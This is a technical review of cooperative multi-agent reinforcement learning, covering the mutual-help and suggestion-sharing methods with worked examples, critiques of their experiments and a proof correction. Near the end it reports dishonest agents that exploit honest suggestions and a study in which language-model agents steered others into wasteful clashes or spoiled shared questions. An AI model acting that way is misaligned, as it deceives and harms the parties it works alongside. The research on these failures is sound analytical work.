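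Pushing leaves robot 1 worse off by only 0.04, so its gate opens. It would leave robot 3 worse off by 0.2, so that gate stays shut. Robot 1 therefore pushes alone, which leaves robot 2 worse off by 0.5. Robot 2's critic may rate this outcome correctly, but the expected action network isn't trained on it. Training replaces the teammates' real actions with the network's own outputs, so the network continues to output a push for both teammates.

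Using the sum of the critics would avoid this. With robot 3 standing still, robot 2's value falls as robot 1 pushes harder, so robot 1 would learn to stop. But if neither robot is pushing at first, the summed critics discourage each of them from starting, and the team never discovers that pushing together is worth 1. The expected action network can discover it, because its search doesn't have to start from the teammates' current actions. This is an advantage of asking for joint help, provided that both gates open.

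### Requests based on a critic's mistakes

An expected action network, like an actor network, tends to choose actions that its critic overrates. With several teammates, it searches a large space of action combinations, many of which the team has rarely tried.

Experience corrects an overrated request only if the teammates follow it or take similar actions through random exploration. If their gates stay shut, the critic may keep overrating the request indefinitely. But a mistaken request does not directly inflate the critics' training targets, because those targets use the agents' actual policies, not the expected actions.

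The helper's gate can make the same kind of error, because it relies on the helper's own critic to rate the requested action, which the helper may rarely have taken. Qiu and colleagues wrote that their 2022 gate recognises better actions "if Q-function is accurate enough". Suppose the critic's error in estimating how much an action reduces the helper's expected return is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gate then accepts an action that really reduces the return by 0.15, three times the slack, about 16% of the time, and refuses an action that doesn't reduce it at all about 31% of the time.

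Errors add up over time as losses do. If each of the two ratings that the gate compares can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, an accepted action can really cost $\eta+2\varepsilon$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{\eta+2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With errors of up to 0.05, this is 3.0 instead of 1.0. Kakade and Langford give a related result for an agent that always picks the action that looks best according to estimated state values. If these estimates can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, the agent's return can fall by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 38 times the error at a discount factor of 0.95. A slack of 0.05 is therefore a meaningful limit only if the critics' errors are much smaller than 0.05.

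### What the helper cannot see

A helper that can't see its teammate's heavy parcel can't learn to help only when the parcel is there. Missing information can also remove the gate's protection, because the gate uses every agent's observations but the helper's policy doesn't.

Suppose robot 2 always wants robot 1 to stop at a junction. If robot 1 stops fully, it loses 0.04 when the aisle behind it is clear, which is 60% of the time, and 0.5 when other robots are queuing there. It loses proportionally less if it stops partially. Robot 1 has no rear sensor, but its critic receives the observations of the robots in the queue. The gate therefore correctly opens when the aisle is clear and stays shut when it is not.

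Robot 1's policy, however, has to choose the same action in both situations. With a help-loss weight of 2, the open gates pull it towards stopping with an average strength of 1.2, while its own critic pulls the other way with an average strength of 0.224. Robot 1 learns to stop every time, including the 40% of times when the gate was closed, and loses 0.224 on average, more than four times the slack. Once it stops almost completely, the gate opens for the queue as well, because going from there to a full stop loses less than 0.05.

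To prevent this, the gate would have to base its decision on the average loss from helping across all the situations that the helper cannot tell apart. That average is 0.224 here, so the gate would reject the help. To estimate it, MH-MARL would have to train a second critic that takes only the helper's observations as input.

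## The 2023 experiments on mutual help

The invented examples above show how the gate can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Qiu and colleagues tested their algorithm on the flocking task from their earlier work.

### Mutual help against four rivals

Qiu and colleagues compared MH-MADDPG with four other algorithms. Plain MADDPG learnt from local rewards, and a second version gave every agent the team reward. DE-MADDPG learnt from both kinds of reward through separate critics. The fourth algorithm added SEAC's experience sharing to MADDPG. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and recorded the success rate and the cumulative reward.

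MH-MADDPG learnt fastest and finished with the highest success rate and reward. MADDPG with the team reward did poorly, even though a team reward removes every conflict of interest between the agents.

The structure of the reward may explain why. In the 2022 version of the task, each of three agents had a reward with six terms, so a team reward sums eighteen terms. An agent's movement directly affects its own six terms and its two teammates' flocking and crossing terms. The other eight, such as a teammate's progress towards the target, depend little on the agent's next action. MADDPG's critics receive every agent's action and could in principle learn which terms each action affects, but they have much more to learn from the same data.

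Later work on flocking suggests the same. In *Learning Efficient Flocking Control based on Gibbs Random Fields*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) split a flock's overall reward into local rewards that included each robot's spacing from its neighbours. With these rewards, 30 simulated robots learnt to flock, while three standard multi-agent methods did poorly.

The team reward did poorly, which makes it harder to explain why mutual help did well. If the main obstacle had been that agents had no reason to cooperate, the team reward should have helped a lot. Mutual help may have done better because it takes teammates' interests into account while each critic still estimates only one agent's return, though this is the explanation most favourable to the method.

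However, the agents may also have gained without making sacrifices, since the gate lets through actions that are better for the helper itself. Setting the slack to zero would help separate these explanations. If the team did just as well, its success would not depend on agents accepting losses. Qiu and colleagues tried only a slack of 0.05.

### Removing one part at a time

MH-MADDPG without the help loss is MADDPG, so the main comparison between the two also serves as the first ablation. It is the most informative ablation because any difference in their results must come from the help loss or from chance.

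In the second ablation, Qiu and colleagues removed the gate, so agents imitated every expected action, even when it looked bad for the agent itself. This slowed early learning, which fits the gate's purpose. The expected actions come from critics that are barely trained at the start, so an agent that imitates every one copies a lot of noise.

But removing the gate also increases the total amount of imitation. If the gate would have been open half the time, removing it doubles how often an agent's teammates influence its training, which leaves its own return with less influence. The slower start could come from this extra imitation and have little to do with which actions the gate rejects. A gate that opened at random, as often as the real one, would have been a useful control. The helper's critic is also untrained at first, so the real gate might not beat a random one in the earliest episodes.

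The ablation is also a weak test of the gate's other purpose, which is to protect the helper from requests that would harm it. Flocking agents mostly have compatible goals, so such requests may be rare. A task in which teammates often made them would be a much better test.

In the third ablation, the agents kept the help loss but lost the term for their own return. They hardly learnt anything.

It may seem odd that a team in which everyone serves everyone else should fail so badly. A small example (invented, like those above) shows how it can happen. Two robots on a line choose positions $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each wants to reach a target at 1 and to stay close to the other:

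$$Q_1=-(x_1-1)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2,\qquad Q_2=-(x_2-1)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Robot 1's position affects $Q_2$ only through the distance between the robots, so the best position for robot 1 under $Q_2$ is wherever robot 2 is. The same holds with the robots swapped. If the robots start at 0.2 and 0.4 and only imitate, they meet somewhere in between and stay there. Each is then in the best position for the other, and imitation alone does not move either toward the target.

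The gate improves this only slightly. Robot 2 rejects the move back to 0.2, which would lower its value from −0.40 to −0.64, while robot 1 accepts the move up to 0.4, and then both stop. If the robots also follow their own critics, they both move to 1.

The flocking task has the same structure. An agent's progress toward the target and its distance from obstacles directly affect its own reward, but they affect its teammates mainly through the shape of the flock. The teammates' critics therefore contain little information about where the agent should fly. The problem is also self-reinforcing, because critics trained on a team that never makes progress have no examples of good flights from which to learn their value.

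The third ablation thus supports keeping the agent's own return in the loss. It is weak evidence for any broader claim, because most additions to a learning algorithm would fail without that algorithm.

### The repeat with paired critics

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATD3, the variant of MADDPG that gives each agent two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Adding mutual help to MATD3 again improved performance. DE-MATD3 and SEAC-MATD3 performed worse than plain MATD3.

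The repeat is valuable because mutual help relies so heavily on critics. Mutual help might have worked only with MADDPG's particular errors, or stopped helping once the critics improved, but it still helped in the repeat. However, the repeat used the same task and a closely related algorithm, so it adds less evidence than a second task would have.

The results for the two competing algorithms are harder to interpret. A version of DE-MADDPG with paired team critics had done best on the bodyguard task, so a drop below the base algorithm is unexpected. A team reward may be a poor training signal in flocking, which would fit the result for MADDPG with a team reward, or DE-MATD3 may have needed different settings.

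The comparison with SEAC is even less certain. SEAC's importance weights are ratios of action probabilities, but the policies in MADDPG and MATD3 output a single action without a probability, so the weights can't be used unchanged. Christianos and colleagues had also seen smaller gains with an algorithm that, like these two, learns from a replay buffer. The result is evidence against sharing experience in this form, but only weak evidence about SEAC as originally designed.

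### How the experiments compare with published standards

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 had tested their algorithms, and proposed a common protocol. The 2023 experiments meet some of its recommendations:

| Recommendation | Experiments on mutual help |
|---|---|
| Ten training runs for each algorithm | Five |
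| More than one environment | One |
| Returns and a measure specific to the task | Cumulative reward and success rate |
| Ablations | Three |
| Results in both plots and tables | Plots only |
| Public code and raw data | None known |

The protocol came out only five months before the mutual-help paper, and these gaps were common at the time, so it would be harsh to treat them as negligence. About a third of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed had no proper measure of uncertainty, many used a single environment, and roughly 40% of those from 2021 had no ablations. By that standard, the mutual-help paper's three ablations and repeat on a second algorithm are rather good, though the gaps still limit what a reader can conclude.

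Five runs of each algorithm can be enough to detect a large difference. If two algorithms were equally good, all five runs of either one would beat all five runs of the other less than 1% of the time (calculated here). Five runs may be too few to detect smaller differences. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the average with five runs, compared with 0.72 with ten.

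The plots make it hard to tell which case applies. One of their scales shows the fifth root of each value. On a fifth-root axis from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.86 to 0.89, roughly SPA-MARL's lead over MADDPG in 2022, takes up 0.7% of the height, while a rise from 0 to 0.01 takes up 40% (calculated here). The other scale is symmetric-logarithmic, so it compresses large positive and large negative numbers alike. Such scales let one plot show both a very poor start and a good finish, but they shrink the differences between algorithms that all do well. Readers can still see the order of the algorithms, but there is no table of final values to show how large mutual help's lead is.

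### One flock

The use of a single task is a more serious weakness than the number of runs. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed public results from 14 StarCraft maps and showed how much the choice of tasks can affect the conclusion. Over all 14 maps, an algorithm called QMIX beat another called VDN. On a subset of six, with two maps each from the easy, medium and hard ones, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster, so a researcher who had only those six maps would have reached a different conclusion in good faith.

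The group had also designed and used the flocking task before, and the slack and the help weight may suit it particularly well. The random maps in the 2022 version did keep agents from succeeding by memorising a layout, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend this sort of test. But random maps vary the obstacles, not the relationship between the agents, which determines whether help is worth giving.

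Qiu and colleagues claim that mutual help has an advantage over methods in which agents teach one another because it can work with agents of different kinds, but they did not test it in a mixed team. They also did not vary the size of the team, although an agent in a larger team receives more requests, and more of them may contradict each other. Finally, they did not test a task in which agents' interests conflict, where a limit on sacrifice would matter most.

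Flocking controllers can be tested under many conditions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested theirs in 90 setups with 10 to 50 robots and 10 to 50 obstacles, then flew it on seven real drones. They measured how well the robots' directions agreed, how far the robots strayed from their intended positions, and how many avoided collisions. Their success rate of around 99% counts individual robots, so it isn't comparable with the 2022 flocking results. If each of 30 robots independently avoided collisions 99% of the time, the whole flock would do so in about 74% of attempts (calculated here).

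### Did the agents help each other?

The experiments measure how well the team did, which is indirect evidence of help. A team's reward can rise because its members make sacrifices for one another or because each has become a better pilot.

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, make this point about coordination in general and show one way to address it. They trained pairs of simulated predators to hunt together and then replaced one member of each pair with a random partner or with a predator from another training run. Two predators gain something from hunting as a pair if they capture more together than their separate performances with random partners would predict.

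A similar swap could test mutual help by putting one agent trained with MH-MADDPG into a flock of MADDPG agents and recording every agent's return. If its teammates earned more than they did with another MADDPG agent in its place, while it earned less, it would be giving up some of its own return to help them. If every agent earned more, including the newcomer, helping would also serve its own interest. It would be simpler to log how often each gate opens and how much return the helper's critic estimates it will lose. Qiu and colleagues report neither what helpers gave up nor how much their teammates gained from it.

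The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues would not have prompted them to do so, because its statistics are meant for teams with a shared reward, where there is only one return to track. With local rewards, a single total can hide an agent that loses reward by helping the others. This is less worrying in a flock of identical agents on random maps, where each is equally likely to be the one that swerves. In a team with fixed roles, the same agent might lose reward every time.

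Atif and colleagues also point out that the protocol has no comparison with agents that act at random and no check on how much of the environment the agents have explored. On the larger of their two grids, which learning method won depended on the rule for choosing between equally rated actions, even though the agents had passed a test against random opponents. Such ties hardly ever occur with continuous actions, but MH-MADDPG has an extra network per agent, with its own size and learning rate. Choices like these can also affect a comparison, and others can't easily check them without public code.

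### Later comparisons

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments as of December 2026, and Qiu and colleagues do not appear to have released their code. The 2025 flocking study compared its controller with hand-written rules, a planning method and other learning algorithms, but not with mutual help.

The closest successor is by Yue Jin, a co-author of the mutual-help paper, and colleagues. Their review of earlier methods does not discuss mutual help. They replaced flocking with four other tasks, all chosen because what is good for one agent can be bad for the team.

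## Exchanging suggestions when interests conflict, 2024 to 2025

In mutual help, each agent's training uses its teammates' observations, actions and critics. One operator can arrange this for its own robots, but agents that belong to different people may have to keep some of this information private. Jin and colleagues give the example of homes on a smart electricity grid. Software in each home weighs comfort against cost, and the price rises when many homes use power at once. Everyone would gain if every home used less at peak times, but each home does best if only its neighbours cut back. The owners may also not want to reveal how much they value comfort.

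Suggestion sharing is a training method for conflicts of this kind. It appeared as a preprint in December 2024, and Jin and colleagues published the refereed version in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2025. As in mutual help, each agent works out what it would like the others to do, but the agents exchange less information and the gate follows a different principle.

### What the agents exchange

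Each agent $i$ learns its own policy $\pi_i$ and, for every neighbour $j$, a suggested policy $\pi_{ij}$ that gives a probability for each of the neighbour's actions. For example, robot 2 might suggest that robot 1 wait at the doorway with probability 0.9 and go first with probability 0.1. Because suggestions are probabilities, the method, unlike the 2023 help loss, works for separate choices such as "wait" and "go". Jin and colleagues intended the method for agents with two to ten actions each.

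After an episode, every agent sends each neighbour two lists, one of its own action probabilities in every state of the episode and one of the probabilities it suggests for that neighbour. Agents do not send rewards, values or network weights, and they exchange the lists only during training.

The lists are fairly short. With 100 time steps and ten actions, they hold 2,000 numbers per neighbour (calculated here). By comparison, the policy networks Jin and colleagues used for two of their tasks had over 260,000 weights between their hidden layers alone.

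The method assumes that every agent sees the complete state. A helper can therefore always see a teammate's heavy parcel, but homes on a real grid would see much less. The method also assumes that each agent is better off when the others cooperate, whether or not it cooperates itself. If this holds, an agent that suggests what is best for itself will suggest that the others cooperate.

### A game in which helping costs 1 and gives 3

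One of the test tasks is a hunt, which Jin and colleagues call cooperative predation. It extends the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Cooperating here means moving towards the prey. With two agents, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1 for each | −4 for agent 1, 0 for agent 2 |
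| Agent 1 defects | 0 for agent 1, −4 for agent 2 | −3 for each |

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities that the agents cooperate. Agent 1's average payoff is then (this and the other calculations on the game are this reference's own)

$$r_1=-3-x_1+3x_2$$

Cooperating always costs an agent 1 and always gives the other agent 3. If both cooperate instead of defecting, each gains 2.

The gate of Qiu and colleagues would block this help. Suppose an agent's action is a speed between 0 and 1, so that the help loss applies, and the payoffs change in proportion. An agent that stands still would lose 1 by moving at full speed, twenty times the slack of 0.05. The gate stays shut whatever the other agent does, because it does not account for their joint gain. A slack above 1 would open the gate, but would also allow pointless help that loses the agent just as much.

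### A lower bound on the team's return

Jin and colleagues support their method with a theorem that relates the team's return to how closely the agents follow suggestions. The theorem builds on a single-agent bound from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). That bound is a new policy's return, as predicted from the old policy's advantages, minus a penalty for how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

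The new theorem needs one more idea. Let $\tilde\pi_i$ describe how the team would behave if agent $i$ kept to its own policy and everyone else followed agent $i$'s suggestions. Each agent thus has its own hypothetical version of the team. With $J$ for the team's return, Theorem 1 states:

$$J_{\text{new}}\ge J_{\text{old}}+\zeta-C\sum_i D_i-f-\sum_i\frac{\kappa_i}{2}\sum_{s,\boldsymbol a}\big(\tilde\pi_i(\boldsymbol a|s)-\boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a|s)\big)^2$$

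Here $\boldsymbol\pi$ is the team's actual joint policy after the update, and $\kappa_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s largest advantage under the old policies.

To illustrate the terms, suppose the two predators play the game above repeatedly in a single state, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the old policies, both always defect, and each suggests that the other defect. After an update, they still defect, but each now suggests that the other cooperate.

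| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{old}}$ | Team return under the old policies | −600 |
| $\zeta$ | Total gain the agents would see if each one's suggestions came true | 600 |
| $C\sum_i D_i$ | Penalty for changes in the agents' own policies | 0 |
| $f$ | A constant that depends only on the old policies | 120,000 |
| Last sum | Penalty for gaps between suggestions and behaviour | 6 |

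The gain $\zeta$ is 600 because each agent would earn 3 more per step if the other cooperated while it went on defecting. Both can't get their wish, and the last sum is supposed to correct for this. It lowers the bound as suggestions and behaviour diverge. In the third row, $D_i$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, in any state, between agent $i$'s old and new policies. Its multiplier is

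$$C=\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,\boldsymbol a}\Big|\sum_i A_i(s,\boldsymbol a)\Big|$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction alone is 39,600. Schulman and colleagues noted that a multiplier this large would allow only very small steps, so in practice they limited the size of each policy change instead.

### What the constant does to the guarantee

In the example, the right-hand side adds up to −120,006. The team's true return is still −600, so the theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to be informative.

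The bound for single agents has a useful property that Theorem 1 lacks. It equals the actual return when the new policy is the same as the old one, so a new policy that raises the bound must also raise the return. In Theorem 1, even if nobody changes anything and every suggestion matches what the neighbour does, the bound is lower than the actual return by

$$f=\sum_i\frac{\kappa_i}{2}\,|\mathcal A|\sum_s d(s)^2$$

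where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of joint actions and $d(s)$ counts the team's visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if it rises by more than $f$.

In the example, $f$ is 300 times the 400 points that the team could gain by switching from defection to full cooperation. The agents' new suggestions raised the bound by 594 without changing the team's return. The bound can also rise while the return falls. If both agents cooperate half the time and each lowers that probability by 0.0003 without changing its suggestions, the bound rises by about 0.03 and the return falls by 0.12.

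The constant is smaller when the team spreads its time over many states. It would be 12 if the advantages stayed the same and visits were spread evenly over 10,000 states. But the last sum weights every state equally, however rarely the team visits it, so an average squared gap of only 0.01 across those 10,000 states would lower the bound by 300.

Jin and colleagues leave $f$ out of their training objective because the new policies and suggestions don't affect it. This is valid because removing a constant doesn't change which choice gives the highest bound. They also point out that $f$ is finite, but a guarantee of steady improvement would need $f$ to be zero.

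### A slip in the proof

One printed step in the proof of Lemma 2, on which the theorem depends, is wrong as it stands, though the error is easy to repair. The lemma limits how much better the agents' hypothetical teams can look than the real one. For agent $i$, the difference is

$$\sum_{s,\boldsymbol a}d(s)\,\big(\tilde\pi_i(\boldsymbol a|s)-\boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a|s)\big)\,A_i(s,\boldsymbol a)$$

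The proof replaces the advantage with its largest size and puts absolute value bars around the remaining sum:

$$\kappa_i\,\Big|\sum_{s,\boldsymbol a}d(s)\,\big(\tilde\pi_i(\boldsymbol a|s)-\boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a|s)\big)\Big|$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so their differences add up to 0, which makes this whole expression 0. The step would mean that a hypothetical team can never look better than the real one, but in the predation example each agent's hypothetical team looks better by 300.

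The absolute value bars belong inside the sum, around each difference. The next step applies the inequality $ab\le\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, with $a$ as the visits to a state and $b$ as the gap between suggestion and behaviour. The rest of the proof is then valid, and Theorem 1 holds as printed.

This inequality is also where $f$ comes from. When the gap $b$ is zero, the left side is zero but $\tfrac12a^2$ remains on the right. A proof that stopped one step earlier would give a bound with the penalty

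$$\sum_i\kappa_i\sum_{s}d(s)\sum_{\boldsymbol a}\big|\tilde\pi_i(\boldsymbol a|s)-\boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a|s)\big|$$

in place of $f$ and the squared gaps. This penalty disappears when suggestions match behaviour, and it weights each state by how often the team visits it. With exact advantages, policies and suggestions that maximised such a bound could not lower the team's return. The weakness is therefore in the chosen form of the bound, and the idea of tying suggestions to behaviour survives it.

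### The training objective

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues tested is several steps removed from the theorem. Agent $i$ adjusts its policy and its suggestions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\xi_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\xi_i)\big)\text{-weighted }\,\xi_N\hat A_i\;-\;\rho\,\hat\kappa_i\sum_{j}\Big(u_{ij}\lVert\pi_{ij}-\pi_j\rVert^2+v_{ij}\lVert\pi_i-\pi_{ji}\rVert^2\Big)\Big]$$

The first part, written out in full, is

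$$\min\big(\xi_i\,\xi_N\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\xi_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\xi_N\hat A_i\big)$$

It trains the agent to increase its own return. $\hat A_i$ is the agent's estimate of the advantage of the team's last joint action, based only on the agent's own rewards and value network. The ratio $\xi_i$ is the new probability of the agent's action divided by the old one. Clipping it between 0.8 and 1.2 removes the incentive to change the policy much further in one round.

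The factor $\xi_N$ trains the suggestions. It is the product of one ratio per neighbour: the probability that agent $i$ suggests for the neighbour's recorded action, divided by the probability that the neighbour itself gave that action. If robot 2 did well when robot 1 waited, training makes robot 2 more likely to suggest that robot 1 wait. Suggestions are learned from recorded experience, whereas an expected action network follows the gradient of a critic. The records come from the latest episode, so they don't include behaviour that a teammate gave up long ago.

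The product of ratios is not itself clipped. With seven neighbours and a ratio of 1.5 for each, it reaches about 17 (calculated here), so a few time steps could dominate an update. The penalties on disagreement should keep the ratios closer to 1.

The second part consists of those two penalties, one on the gap between agent $i$'s suggestion and the neighbour's behaviour, and one on the gap between agent $i$'s behaviour and the neighbour's suggestion. Their weight is $\rho\hat\kappa_i$, where $\rho$ is a constant set by the designer and $\hat\kappa_i$ is the average size of the agent's advantages. The theorem uses the largest size, but Jin and colleagues chose the average because overestimated values would distort it less. The gains and penalties apply to the same recorded moments, so rarely visited states no longer count as much as common ones.

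### A gate that opens when self-interest resists

The switches $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are gates, equal to 1 when their penalty applies and 0 otherwise. For the agent's own behaviour, the penalty applies if

$$\frac{\pi_i(a_i|s)}{\pi_{ji}(a_i|s)}\,\hat A_i\ \ge\ \hat A_i$$

The inequality holds when training would widen the disagreement between the agent and its neighbour. If the advantage is positive, training makes the recorded action more likely, so the inequality holds when the agent already takes that action at least as often as its neighbour suggests. If the advantage is negative, training makes the action less likely, so the inequality holds when the agent already takes it no more often than its neighbour suggests.

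Suppose both predators cooperate with probability 0.3, and agent 2 suggests that agent 1 cooperate with probability 0.9:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Advantage to agent 1 | Effect on agent 1's cooperation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 1.4 | Increases | Off |
| Cooperates, defects | −1.6 | Decreases | On |
| Defects, cooperates | 2.4 | Decreases | On |
| Defects, defects | −0.6 | Increases | Off |

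When both agents cooperate, agent 1 does better than average because of agent 2, but training also credits agent 1's own cooperation. This already moves agent 1 towards the suggestion, so no penalty is necessary. The second and third outcomes, which together occur 42% of the time, push agent 1 away from the suggestion, and the penalty counteracts that push.

The gate in mutual help protects the helper, whereas this gate does not limit how much an agent can lose by helping. It applies the penalty exactly when pursuing the agent's own interest would increase the disagreement.

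### How suggestions weigh gains against costs

An agent that had to obey every suggestion would do many pointless favours. The second penalty, which applies to the suggestions, can prevent this. A simplified version of the predation game shows how. In this version, each penalty is always active and the combined weight $\rho\hat\kappa_i$ is 2.5 for both agents.

Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and $q$ the probability that agent 2 suggests it. A force of $10(q-x)$ pulls $x$ and $q$ towards each other. The reward agent 1 loses by cooperating adds a downward force of 1 on $x$, and the reward agent 2 gains adds an upward force of 3 on $q$. So $x$ rises whenever $q-x$ is above 0.1, and $q$ rises whenever $q-x$ is below 0.3.

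If the gap starts outside this range, the two pulls bring it back in. Inside the range, both numbers rise until agent 2 suggests cooperating with certainty. Agent 1's probability of cooperating then settles at 0.9. If the favour took three points from agent 1 and gave agent 2 only one, both numbers would fall instead. Agent 1 would stop cooperating, and agent 2's suggestion would settle at 0.1.

The agents thus compare the gain with the loss without either revealing its rewards, which the 2023 gate cannot do. At a combined weight of 0.25 or less, however, agent 1 would never cooperate, even if agent 2 always suggested it. The real algorithm applies the penalties only some of the time, so they need a larger weight to have the same effect.

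The comparison is also distorted when one agent's returns vary much less than the other's, because the penalty on agent 2's suggestions is proportional to the average size of agent 2's own advantages. With equal weights, agent 1 refuses a favour that would lose it 0.04 and gain agent 2 only 0.001. But if agent 2's advantages were on average a hundredth the size of agent 1's, agent 2 would request the favour much more strongly relative to the penalty, and agent 1 would accept as long as its own penalty was strong enough.

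### Four tasks and five rivals

Jin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, three adapted from earlier research and the fourth, predation, of their own design. The penalty constant $\rho$ differed greatly between them:

| Task | What the agents face | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Eating an apple earns 1 point. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing. | 1,000 |
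| Harvest | Eating an apple earns 1 point. Apples grow back faster where more are left. | 0.1 |
| Navigation | Each agent earns more the closer it is to its own landmark. | 1 |
| Predation | Approaching the prey is costly for the agent and good for the others. | 0.1 |

The largest setting is 10,000 times the smallest. Part of this range must come from differences between the tasks, since the average size of the advantages already adjusts the penalty to the scale of the rewards. Using the method on a new task would probably require searching a wide range of settings.

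The five rivals share more information, or need a central trainer or extra rewards:

- **Value parameter sharing** has each agent blend the weights of its value network with those of its neighbours.
- **Value sharing** averages the outputs of these networks and leaves the weights private.
- **Policy parameter sharing** has each agent learn policies for the whole team and blend their weights with its neighbours' versions.
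- **Centralised learning** trains one value function on the sum of all rewards, and a separate policy for each agent.
- **Moral rewards** are extra points for behaviour that the designer considers cooperative, such as cleaning the river, leaving apples uneaten or approaching the prey.

Jin and colleagues trained each method five times on each task and compared the team's total return per agent and time step, excluding the moral rewards. They could not apply moral rewards to navigation, where no particular action counts as cooperative.

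Suggestion sharing matched or beat the methods that share values or policy parameters on every task. It outperformed both kinds of value sharing and learnt faster than policy parameter sharing. It beat centralised learning only in some cases. Moral rewards were also competitive and gave the best result in one case. They have a considerable advantage because the designer tells the agents which behaviour is cooperative, while agents that share suggestions have to discover this from their own rewards.

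Surprisingly, centralised learning, which directly optimises the team's total reward, did not perform best in every environment. Jin and colleagues suspect that it rarely encountered successful cooperation to learn from. This is plausible for Cleanup, where one agent's cleaning may achieve nothing until the waste falls below the threshold. It fits the two-agent predation payoffs less well, where the team's total rises from −6 to −4 when one agent cooperates and to −2 when both do, so even partial cooperation is rewarded.

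MH-MARL was not among the baselines, so there is no direct evidence on which of the two methods works better. Predation would be a good task for comparing them if someone adapted MH-MARL to discrete actions.

As in the flocking experiments, the team's total reward doesn't show which agents gave up reward to achieve it. In Cleanup, the total can be high when agents take turns cleaning the river, but also when one agent does all the cleaning and earns nothing.

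### Did the agents follow the suggestions?

In the two-agent version of predation, Jin and colleagues recorded how often the agents cooperated, what they suggested and how far their behaviour differed from the suggestions they received. These measurements give more direct evidence of how the method works than the flocking experiments gave for mutual help.

Both agents learnt to cooperate almost all the time. The share of suggestions in favour of moving towards the prey approached 1, and the mean squared gap between suggestions and behaviour approached 0. Since the suggestions came to favour cooperation almost every time, the gap must have closed because the agents followed them, not because they gave up asking for help that they never got.

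Setting $\rho$ to zero in an ablation removed both penalties, and performance dropped significantly. Without the penalties, a neighbour's suggestion has no influence on how an agent acts, so each agent pursues only its own return. The ablation therefore resembles the one that removed the help loss from MH-MADDPG. It supports the penalties as a whole but does not test the gate, which applies them only when self-interest widens the disagreement. A version with both penalties always on would have tested whether the gate matters.

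### Fewer neighbours, fewer exchanges

Jin and colleagues also tried to reduce the method's overhead for larger teams, testing two versions on predation with eight agents. In one, each agent exchanged suggestions with a random selection of the others. In the other, agents exchanged suggestions only at every other learning update. Both versions remained competitive, but halving the frequency reduced performance more than limiting the number of neighbours did.

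The agents' behaviour between exchanges probably explains the difference. When no new suggestions arrive, they drop both penalties and the factor $\xi_N$ and update their policies independently. In a prisoner's dilemma, such an update pushes every agent towards defection, and the next exchange must reverse that push. With fewer neighbours, each update still includes some penalty for ignoring the others.

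The number of networks is the main obstacle to larger teams. If every agent makes suggestions to every other, a team of $N$ agents has $N^2$ policy networks, or 64 for eight agents and 2,500 for fifty. MH-MARL would need only 150 networks for fifty agents (calculated here), not counting slowly updated copies, but each of its expected action networks would have to output actions for 49 teammates. Jin and colleagues similarly propose reducing the number by giving each agent one network, with separate outputs for its own policy and for each suggestion.

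### Private rewards, visible behaviour

Jin and colleagues claim that agents reveal less by exchanging suggestions than they would by sharing rewards, values or entire policies. They offer no formal privacy guarantee and did not measure how much information leaks.

An agent that sends its action probabilities reveals its policy in every state of the episode. On the electricity grid, neighbours would learn how likely a home is to run its heating at each hour, which could show when the owners are out. Suggestions can also reveal information about rewards. In the simplified game above, agent 2's suggestion settled 0.1 above agent 1's behaviour when the favour was worth 1 point to agent 2. If the favour had been worth 2 points, still less than agent 1 would lose by doing it, the suggestion would have settled at 0.2. A neighbour that knew the penalty weight could calculate the favour's value from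 the gap. Jin and colleagues suggest cryptography or differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual data, as possible remedies.

### Suggestions that are not honest

The method also assumes that agents share their suggestions truthfully. Even an honest suggestion serves the agent that makes it, but the penalty on suggestions pulls it towards the neighbour's actual behaviour. A dishonest agent could ignore this penalty and ask for full cooperation every time. It could also ignore the penalty on its own behaviour and never help in return.

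In the simplified predation game, two honest agents each cooperate with probability 0.9 and receive an average of −1.2. If agent 2 cheats in both ways, agent 1 still cooperates with probability 0.9, because its penalty depends on agent 2's suggestions, not on agent 2's actions. Agent 2's average then rises to −0.3, while agent 1's falls to −3.9. Jin and colleagues propose reputation systems or rewards for honesty for future research.

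*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, offers some indirect evidence that incentives affect the advice agents give. Five agents earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every word they generated. Before each round, every agent recommended an action to every other. Agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward, so sending two agents to the same question was usually wasteful.

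The agents more often recommended such clashes to others, while avoiding them themselves, when told to maximise their own energy than when told to maximise the group's. Some of these recommendations may have been poor planning, since sending two agents to one question isn't always irrational. The agents rarely did damage openly. When Hansen and colleagues let them spoil a question for everyone at little loss to themselves, only one of the five did so, four times in total and only under the selfish instructions.

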